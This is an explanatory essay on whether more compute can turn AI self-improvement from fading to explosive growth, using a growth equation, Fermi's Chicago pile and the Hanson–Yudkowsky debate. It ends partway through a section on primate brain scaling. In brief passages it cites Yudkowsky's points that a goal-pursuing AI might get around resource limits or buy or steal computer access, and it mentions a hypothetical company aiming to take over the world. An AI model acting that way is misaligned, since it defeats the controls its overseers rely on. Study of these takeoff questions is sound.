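# Whether adding compute or resources can change the qualitative dynamics of self-improving AI

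## What would count as a change in kind, and not only in speed?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build the next one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

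"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the argument depends on a further assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010) and named this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each machine could improve on the last forever and the total gain could still be small. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the compounded gain never passes about 21%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for an input that the AI cannot supply.

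The same economists complain that researchers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for AI research that runs without people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. That sense is more useful here because it doesn't assume how the process grows.

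"Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the dispute over how fast this would happen, starting with a 2008 debate. The economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual takeoff lasting decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. He thought that once researchers had human-like AI, added compute and the AIs' own new abilities would quickly carry it to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later took up the gradual side and proposed a test of it. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. A slow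 takeoff would give governments and developers time to notice what was happening, test weaker systems and correct mistakes. In a fast one, they would have to rely on what they had prepared in advance.

The dispute was still going in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update with the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title (listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, helps explain why the dispute persists. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then builds better AI, but at least four frictions work against this loop. Returns to research diminish, experiments need compute and training needs data, some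 tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. Nobody has measured all four frictions well, so people who agree on the mechanism can still disagree by decades.

### The resources

An AI company uses compute, the calculating work that chips do, in at least three ways that matter for self-improvement. Training compute goes into producing a model, and more of it can yield a more capable model even without new research ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, including models that work as AI researchers, so more of it enlarges the automated workforce. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, and the amount available limits how many of the workforce's ideas can be tried.

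Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. They found no public data on how much compute is used to run AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This estimate covers the size of the workforce, but not whether there would be enough compute for experiments to keep it busy.

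All three uses depend on the hardware stock, meaning the chips that exist at a given moment. Software improvements can make a fixed stock do more, and developers can use them in research almost immediately. Adding to the stock requires manufacturing and construction, which typically take years. Money buys chips and pays human researchers, who are a resource in their own right as long as AI cannot do the whole job.

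Most of these resources have been growing quickly for reasons that don't require recursion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, divides the past decade's growth in "effective compute" into three factors: computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given performance) by about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give roughly a tenfold increase each year. The second factor is money from outside the self-improvement loop. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-improvement, since buying more chips each year can also produce it. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can keep up without any growth in outside inputs such as human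 labour or training compute.

How a resource arrives also matters. A developer can receive a single large delivery of chips, a supply that grows every year, or chips that the AI's own work has paid for or helped to make, which is a much stronger assumption. In the last case, the resource is part of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper on the economics of innovation, treats money this way, with higher output financing further research.

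### What stays fixed when a program improves itself

People who argue about "a fixed algorithm that improves itself" often mean different things by it. On one reading, only the starting program is fixed. A programmer writes it once and adds nothing later, but the program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. Chalmers points out that such a program could in principle start far below human intelligence and still surpass it, if it had the right capacity to amplify itself. He mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 "Gödel machine" as a theoretical example, though nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote. He thought it unclear whether real systems below human level would have this capacity.

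On the other reading, an outer procedure stays fixed while everything else is open to revision. The procedure might be to propose a change, test the changed version, keep it if it scores better, and repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a narrow case, in which a fixed agent repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold (the surrounding program that supplies a language model with tools and instructions). The paper predicts some improvement but calls a runaway "very unlikely" while the model itself stays the same. This is a judgement, not a result, but the reasoning is sensible: the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains from redesigning it should soon run out.

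A fixed outer procedure does not by itself determine how the system will grow. For example, the rule might be to ask the current model for a change to its own training, test the change, and keep it if it helps. The rule stays the same, but the model changes, and a better model may propose better changes. Later rounds can be more productive than earlier ones if the part of the system that finds improvements is itself improving. Otherwise, extra compute only increases the number of attempts per hour.

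### Level, rate and form

An increase in resources can do three things to a growing system. It can raise the level of capability, it can raise the rate at which capability grows, or it can change the form of the growth. A small equation keeps them apart:

dA/dt = b·A^n

Here A is capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The growth exponent n determines how strongly that speed depends on current capability. Doubling A multiplies the speed by about 1.4 when n is 0.5, by 2 when n is 1, and by about 2.8 when n is 1.5. The coefficient b covers everything that scales the speed without changing n. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that equations of this kind are common in recent models of recursive self-improvement, although the letters vary. Economists would call n an elasticity, the percentage change in speed that follows from a 1% change in A.

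Dividing both sides of the equation by A^n and integrating gives the solution. If A starts at 1, then A = e^(bt) when n is 1, and A = [1 + (1 − n)·b·t]^(1/(1 − n)) for any other n. The three cases below use b = 1.

| Growth exponent | Solution | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| n = 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| n = 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | no finite value |

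The three systems look fairly similar at t = 1, but their doubling times differ more clearly. With n = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second 1.17 and the third 1.66, so each takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With n = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With n = 1.5, the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units. The times keep shrinking at this rate, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of exactly 2 units, which is why the curve has no value at t = 2. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it would also reach infinity in a finite time.

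If b doubles, as it would if new machines let the same research go twice as fast, every waiting time halves. The first doubling with n = 0.5 takes 0.41 units instead of 0.83, and the curve with n = 1.5 reaches infinity at t = 1 instead of t = 2. But doublings that were getting longer still get longer, and in the same ratio, so only the rate of growth has changed.

A change of level moves the system ahead on its existing curve. Suppose a large delivery of chips lets a developer quadruple A at once, leaving b and n unchanged. The system jumps to a point it would have reached anyway, at t = 2 if n is 0.5, at about t = 1.4 if n is 1, and at t = 1 if n is 1.5. It then continues from there as it would have done, so the developer saves time and nothing else changes. Only a change in n, from below 1 to 1 or above, moves the system to another row of the table.

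Changes in rate still matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers an AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its progress. Society would then face a decade's worth of advances every year, with many of the dangers that people associate with an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a modelling study, similarly finds that feedback too weak to amplify itself can still make high levels of capability arrive much sooner. A process can also be explosive in form but grow very slowly for a long time. With n = 1.5 and b = 0.01, the system needs about 59 units of time to double once, while in that time the system with n = 0.5 and b = 1 grows more than 900-fold.

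Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from confusing these two properties. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and call it a "qualitative shift". But a large enough increase in b would produce that acceleration with n unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, which is a claim about form and much more demanding. Two readers using these different definitions could agree on every number and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had happened.

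### How far to trust the curve

The infinite value in the table is a property of the equation. According to the Forethought paper, probably nobody working in the field expects real capability to become infinite, and such models describe only a limited stretch of growth. Exponential models have the same limitation. Populations grow exponentially for a while, then level off in an S-shaped curve because of crowding or hunger. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to level off super-exponential growth too, well before any infinite point. Capability could still rise a lot before then. If the system with n = 1.5 followed its curve up to A = 400 and then stopped growing, the equation would have correctly described a 400-fold rise and failed only for the last twentieth of the time before the predicted infinite point.

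Not every super-exponential process grows to infinity by a fixed date. In the equation above, capability does so whenever n is greater than one, because A is raised to a constant power. The Forethought paper gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, where the percentage rate rises without limit but capability is finite at every date.

There is also the matter of what A measures. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Chalmers had made a related point about Good's argument, that wherever it succeeds on one measure of intelligence there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. So a verdict on form means little unless the measure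 stays the same before and after the resources are added. (Singular growth is sturdier in this respect, since the logarithm of a quantity that runs to infinity also runs to infinity, and on the same date.)

Sudden consequences can also make steady exponential growth look like a change in kind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. Anyone living through that later year would say that everything had changed, but the growth was exponential throughout, with n = 1 and a constant b.

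### Two positions

As long as n is constant, adding compute that acts only on A or b cannot change the form of growth. Anyone who believes it can must therefore explain how n changes. One possibility is that n depends on capability. An AI that can do a few research tasks may add little to the next AI, while one that can do nearly all of them may add a great deal, so a single jump in capability could move the system into a region where growth takes another form. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like this by not assuming constant elasticities, though they warn that an acceleration that starts this way may stop. Another possibility is that the added resource becomes part of the feedback loop and starts to grow with capability.

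Those who expect a threshold think that below a certain amount of compute, each improvement leads to smaller ones until progress dies down, and that above it, improvements feed on each other. A nuclear pile behaves similarly when one more layer is enough to start a self-sustaining reaction. Their opponents think that whether improvements build on each other depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how long they take to test, and that more machines only speed up the same process. The two views make different predictions about a system whose doublings are getting longer. If the opponents are right, extra compute will shorten every doubling, but each will still take longer than the last. A case in which each doubling starts to take less time than the last after compute is added would support the threshold view.

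## How does the chain-reaction argument run, and where does it fail?

The comparison between minds and nuclear piles is older than Good's intelligence explosion. Turing (1950) used it to answer an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He wrote that one could picture such a machine as a piano string that sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent, or as an atomic pile too small to sustain a chain reaction. A neutron entering that pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the same neutron would very likely set off a disturbance that kept growing until it destroyed the pile.

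Turing compared ideas to neutrons and thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical and respond to one idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too but didn't answer, and he classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. He did not apply the comparison to machines that redesign themselves. Later in the paper, though, he gave an early description of a fixed outer procedure when he described a learning machine whose permanent rules govern how it acquires and revises lesser ones, much as a constitution governs how laws change.

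Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the pile into the argument about self-improving AI in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), an essay written during his debate with Robin Hanson. He returned to it in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The story appears again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

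### Fermi's experiment

In late 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by the graphite or other material, and some split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. When the team added layer 57, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1.

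On 2 December the team pulled out the last strip in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled at a new, higher value, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the strip pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would climb without levelling off. By Yudkowsky's account, k was now 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky's point was that, despite the small difference between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006, someone who expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56 would have been disastrously wrong.

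Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, also puts k at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out, but gives a doubling time of about a minute. The rise may have been slower in the first run because the last strip was still partly inside the pile. This difference doesn't affect the argument about AI.

To see why 1 is special, follow a single neutron. It leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

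1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, and about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. Uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so a pile always has a source. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the steady neutron level below criticality as the strength of that source multiplied by 1/(1 − k). That is why the level in Chicago kept settling at higher values as the strip came out. When k is above 1, each generation is larger than the one before, and the sum has no limit.

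The number of neutrons N follows dN/dt = [(k − 1)/T]·N, where T is the generation time. This has the same form as dA/dt = b·A^n, with n = 1. As k passes 1, b changes from negative to positive, but n stays the same. The pile therefore supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Adding material can turn a fading process into a self-sustaining one, which is a change in kind. But the new process is exponential, with a constant doubling time, and adding more bricks would only shorten that time, not produce the faster kind of growth that occurs when n is above 1.

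The speed of the reaction depends on T as well as k. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a pile that doubles every two minutes has an average generation of about 0.1 seconds. This is surprisingly slow for nuclear physics because about 0.6% of the neutrons are "delayed": they come from the later breakdown of fission products, which lengthens the average generation. Without them, k in Fermi's pile would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky calculates that if k had been 1.0006 for the "prompt" neutrons alone, those released by the fission itself, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. In a nuclear bomb, k for prompt neutrons is around 2.3.

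### Why size matters

A neutron released near the surface of a pile can easily escape before it meets another uranium atom. As the pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, from the same handbook, splits k into the value it would have in an infinitely large pile, from which nothing can escape, and the share of neutrons that stay inside a finite pile.

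k = infinite-pile value × share that stays inside

A pile with an infinite-pile value of 1.05 becomes self-sustaining once it keeps more than 95.2% of its neutrons. With a value below 1, no size is enough, because the pile would have to keep more than 100% of them. A sphere's critical radius is roughly π·M/√(infinite-pile value − 1), where M measures how far neutrons typically travel before something absorbs them. Fermi's team estimated M² at about 700 square centimetres in its materials, which gives the following sizes.

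| Infinite-pile value | Share that must stay inside | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 90.9% | 2.6 m |
| 1.05 | 95.2% | 3.7 m |
| 1.02 | 98.0% | 5.9 m |
| 1.01 | 99.0% | 8.3 m |
| 0.99 | impossible | none |

Slightly worse material needs a much larger pile to sustain a chain reaction. If the material's multiplication factor drops from 1.05 to 1.01, the required volume grows about 11-fold, and at 0.99 no pile of any size can sustain the reaction.

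The first test structures Fermi's group built, at Columbia University, had infinite-pile values of 0.87 and then 0.918, so no quantity of those materials could have sustained a reaction. Better materials raised the value above 1. In the Chicago tests, a better grade of graphite raised it from 1.032 to 1.039, and replacing uranium oxide with uranium metal added about 0.03 more. The finished pile averaged about 1.054, so it needed to keep about 95% of its neutrons to sustain a reaction. Adding layer 57 made that possible only because the team had already spent over a year improving the materials.

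Fermi found the critical layer by extrapolating from measurements made as the pile grew. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured the foil's activity. If the infinite-pile value were exactly 1, this activity would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, so the squared radius divided by the activity would stay constant. If the value is above 1, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. By the same reasoning, it would rise if the value were below 1. In Fermi's figures, the ratio fell from 390 at layer 15 to 320 at layer 19, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56.

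These measurements were a better guide than the earlier theory. The U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 history of the bomb project, notes that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. The tests on small piles had underestimated the infinite-pile values, though by only 0.003 or 0.004 according to Fermi. He based his famous prediction on observations of the actual pile as it grew.

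### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky was careful about how much he claimed. In 2008 he called the analogy "inexact" and left it "as an exercise for the reader", and in 2013 he added a footnote to say that he intended no argument by analogy. Readers have taken an argument from the story all the same. It needs four premises:

1. A loop of self-improvement has something like k, in that each improvement leads on average to a certain number of further improvements of similar size.
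2. More resources, such as compute, raise that number.
3. With enough resources, the number can pass 1.
4. Once it does, improvement outruns human response.

If k is below 1, a loop with these properties would behave like Chalmers's example of halving gains, which is equivalent to a pile with k = 0.5. A developer who kept adding compute would see somewhat larger totals each time, and might conclude that the next addition would have a similar effect.

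### Does a loop of improvements have a k?

Unlike neutrons, software improvements are not interchangeable. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* concedes that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each one has to be new. Yudkowsky replies that if improvements lead to further improvements regularly enough, we can still ask how many each one leads to on average.

Such an average is useful only if it stays fairly steady. The pile used up hardly any of its uranium in 28 minutes, so k stayed where the cadmium strip had left it. But research uses up its easiest ideas first. Suppose each improvement at first leads to 1.2 others of the same size, and this number drops by 5% every generation. The loop starts well above the threshold, and the gains grow for four generations. Then they shrink, and the total never exceeds about 14 times the first gain. Better AI could also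 raise the number by making the next improvement easier to find. Whether this makes up for the scarcer ideas is an empirical question, which growth models express using the recursive reproduction number, a quantity closely related to k.

Yudkowsky's own examples show how hard it is to find the steady multiplication factor his argument needs. He distinguishes cycles, in which the same thing happens repeatedly, from cascades, in which one thing leads to a different one. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Great insights also led to others, but he admits that nobody could repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, and then three times as powerful. The multiplication factor describes a cycle, but most of the intellectual history in the essay consists of cascades, which can produce sudden progress without a steady factor.

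Another problem is that the type of growth depends on how capability is measured. Suppose improvements of 10, 11 and 12.1 follow one another at equal intervals, each 1.1 times as large as the last. Capability grows super-exponentially if these numbers are percentage gains, but only exponentially if they are fixed amounts of capability. Physicists can measure a nuclear chain reaction by counting neutrons, but no score is an equally clear measure of AI capability.

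In 2013 Yudkowsky extended the idea to the world economy. Because output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, he gave the economy a metaphorical k of about 1, or slightly more. A reader of his report objected that by this standard a bank account is more explosive than a heap of uranium. The comparison is fair, since an account that pays 2% a year has a k of 1.02, against 1.0006 for Fermi's pile. Yet the account takes 35 years to double, and the pile took two minutes. The value of k means little without the length of a generation. Physics determines that length for neutrons, but nothing determines it for the economy. If world output doubles every 25 years, its k is 1.028 with a generation of one year and 2 with a generation of 25 years. Steady exponential growth therefore shows that k is above 1, but not that it is only slightly above 1. And no constant k, however large, would make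 growth faster than exponential.

The first premise is true only in a weaker form. A self-improvement loop can have a number that shows whether its gains are growing or shrinking at a given moment and on a given measure. There is no reason to expect that number to stay constant, so its rising above 1 would not by itself mean that improvement will continue for long.

### Does compute raise it?

Adding compute could affect the loop in several ways, and some would not bring it closer to the threshold. If every step ran twice as fast, each improvement would still lead to only as many others as before, so a loop with a factor of 0.9 would fade twice as fast. A single large jump in capability resembles a burst of neutrons from outside. In a pile with k = 0.9, a thousand extra neutrons give 10,000 in total, and then the reaction dies out. To have the effect that extra bricks had in Chicago, compute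 has to make each improvement lead to more improvements than before.

Critics of the analogy also object to its structure. A pile has two variables: the amount of material, which fixes k, and the number of neutrons, which can grow explosively but has no effect on k. The simplest models of self-improvement have a single variable, intelligence, which is used to build more intelligence. Fire may be a better comparison, because burning both produces heat and requires it. A burning log goes out unless it is hot enough to sustain its own heat.

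What one should expect from added compute depends on whether compute is more like a match or like the bricks in a nuclear pile. A match can start a fire that continues after the match has gone. If compute works this way, a temporary increase could lift an AI system past a level of capability at which it sustains its own progress, and removing the chips later would not necessarily stop it. The reaction in a pile continues only while the bricks stay in place, and pushing the cadmium back in stops it however many neutrons are present. If compute works like the bricks, the self-improvement loop lasts only as long as the compute does.

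AI companies don't fit either picture exactly. Like the pile, they have two variables, a stock of hardware and a level of capability. But capability can also affect how productive the next round of research is, as if the neutrons in a pile could purify its graphite. I think this makes the critics' point more an amendment to the second premise than a refutation. Fermi's arithmetic assumes a fixed k, so it can't be applied to AI unchanged.

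*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens its collection of posts from 2008 with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which plans to use each of its tools to improve the others until it can take over the world. Hanson accepted that tools improve one another in cycles. But he objected that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he thought that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

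Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart then led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

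Hanson later made the point more broadly in a book passage, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He compares minds to cities and economies, where overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail", and argues that neither basic research nor a few geniuses account for most progress. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cited the record speeds and efficiencies of locomotives, which rose fairly smoothly, and academic fields, where the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. These are reasonable grounds for expecting most advances to be small. However, this evidence comes from people and institutions that could not redesign their own researchers. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post also complained that Hanson's sources for the book passage were weaker than his assertions,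 and Muehlhauser agreed.

Small innovations can still produce a chain reaction, just as single neutrons do in a nuclear pile. Hanson's point matters for how large the "pile" has to be. If most of the ideas that build on a company's improvement arise elsewhere, extra compute for that company does little to make its improvement self-sustaining, and the relevant pile is the whole economy. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a similar scenario, which he calls "intelligence combustion" and attributes loosely to Hanson. In it, AI does a growing share of the world's mental work, and economic growth gradually speeds up, perhaps until output doubles every year or every month.

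Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's team failed mainly because its output was slow to feed back into its own work. He pointed out in 2013 that humans have never been able to reinvest the proceeds of an invention in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. Automation offers another answer to Hanson. Chan and colleagues think one developer could run millions of automated researchers. These might amount to a large community of tool builders if copies of a few models came up with ideas as varied as those of a real community, but nobody knows whether they would.

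### Could it pass 1, and could anyone tell?

Yudkowsky also sets out the case for a loop that stays below 1, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". For many tasks in computer science, computing power has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would then gain log(w), reinvesting that gain would give log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 4.605, 4.650, 4.651 and then barely changes. He mainly replies that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in ability, though he calls his own version of this "incredibly oversimplified".

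Fermi could predict which layer would make his pile go critical because he understood fission and could measure the pile. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a precise prediction for AI, and hopes only for an answer to the rougher question of whether a self-improving AI can go critical at all. One reader of the 2008 essay had already argued that Fermi is a poor example for someone warning that models of the future may fail, because he succeeded by trusting a precise model. In the debate, Hanson claimed to have a model, while Yudkowsky urged doubt. Another reader answered that Hanson's model was only a rough line through a few historical events, but granted that Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model either.

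*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* treats this ignorance as a reason for caution. It is set in a world where nobody understands why the bricks get warmer when people bring them together. One character, Simplicio, sees no reason to stop stacking, since scientists can't agree on where the danger begins. The other, Salviati, answers that a self-reinforcing process has a threshold somewhere, and that disagreement about where is all the more reason to stop.

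Salviati's answer is persuasive as advice about risk, but it assumes too much about the physics. A pile built from the Columbia materials would also have become more active as it grew. But with an infinite-pile value of 0.87, it could multiply the neutrons from its source by at most 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, and adding bricks would never make it explode. Someone who saw only that the bricks reinforced one another could not tell this harmless pile from Fermi's. Salviati would also have needed to know whether the infinite-pile value was above 1.

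A trend can help settle the question even without a full theory. Fermi's ratio was already falling between layers 15 and 19, some 37 layers before the critical point, which was evidence that the pile would go critical if it became large enough. For AI, the comparable evidence would be how the gains from an improvement change as resources grow. That trend is harder to identify and extrapolate. Fermi knew which ratio to plot, and he knew that four more layers of the same material would extend the old trend. AI developers change their models and methods as they add resources, so an earlier trend may not continue.

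### Would it outrun people?

A self-sustaining loop's growth rate depends mostly on its generation time. After Fermi's pile crossed the threshold, people still had minutes to react because of delayed neutrons. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* stresses that this safe range was narrow, since a further rise in k of about 0.65% would have made the pile critical on prompt neutrons alone.

Yudkowsky uses "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting software or by buying or stealing access to existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. New chips would then correspond to delayed neutrons. Suppose each improvement led to 1.2 others, and 0.5 of those depended on chips that did not yet exist. The loop would sustain itself, but only at the pace of chip manufacturing, because without new chips each improvement would lead to only 0.7 others. In uranium, the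 range in which growth is self-sustaining but slow is less than 1% wide. Nothing suggests that the range is equally narrow in AI, and it could be wide if hardware accounts for a large share of progress.

Other differences make the pile look safer than AI. Yudkowsky points out that an agent pursuing goals may look for ways around an obstacle, so a limit on its resources might not hold the way a pile's cadmium control rods do. Good theory can also miss something. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Neither point shows that a self-improvement loop would be fast, but both affect how useful a given amount of time would be.

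The sudden arrival of nuclear weapons lends the argument no further support, as Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. The jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with no natural energy source in between. Chain reactions were not new, since older explosives also depended on them.

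Grace also considers whether critical mass might explain the jump indirectly, by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons that would have made progress more gradual. But scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over those years, explosives would still have advanced as much in that time as in about a thousand years at the earlier rate. The behaviour of a single pile therefore explains very little of the historical leap, and the leap is no evidence that AI will arrive abruptly. The chain-reaction argument concerns only what happens inside one system as it grows.

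### What would play the part of leakage?

Extra bricks worked in Chicago because they reduced the share of neutrons that escaped, without improving the material itself. An argument that more compute could carry a self-improving program past a threshold depends on there being a similar loss, one that holds back self-improvement and shrinks as resources grow.

Some obstacles to AI progress are unlikely to shrink with scale in this way. If good ideas become harder to find as research advances, that is a property of the subject, and more chips won't change it, just as a larger pile doesn't improve poor graphite. Other losses seem to fit the threshold view better. A laboratory short of experiment compute has to drop ideas it cannot test, including some that would have led to others. As Hanson emphasised, a small project also depends on outsiders to follow up much of what it finds. A large one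 might do more of this itself. The size of both losses is unknown, and unlike a pile's ratio of surface to volume, neither is guaranteed to shrink as the project grows. Even if both disappeared, it is unclear whether one improvement in AI would lead to more than one other.

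## Do brains and language models show that more of the same can produce something new?

Nobody has a theory of minds comparable to Fermi's theory of neutrons, so people who expect AI to cross a threshold look for a precedent, usually the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar layout, and the two lineages separated only about seven million years ago. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as twigs to fish for termites. If a brain a few times larger made that much difference, perhaps a few times as much compute could do the same for an AI system.

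*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* extends the comparison back to rhesus monkeys. The number of neurons rose roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than the monkeys, but humans developed mathematics and spaceships. On this view, increases in size can bring ordinary improvements for a long time before a further increase produces something different in kind. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion cautiously in 2008, writing that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*).

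### Is the human brain a larger monkey brain?

By cell count, the human brain is largely an enlarged version of other primate brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share much like that in other primates. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain" in its subtitle. Her later review, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), attributes human cognitive abilities simply to the very large number of neurons, which is close to claiming that more of the same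 was enough.

However, how a brain is built matters as well as its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent needs a brain about 35 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, while a primate needs one only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh around 35 kilograms. Growth helped primates because their brains already had a design that scaled well, much as extra layers helped Fermi only after his team had found good enough graphite.

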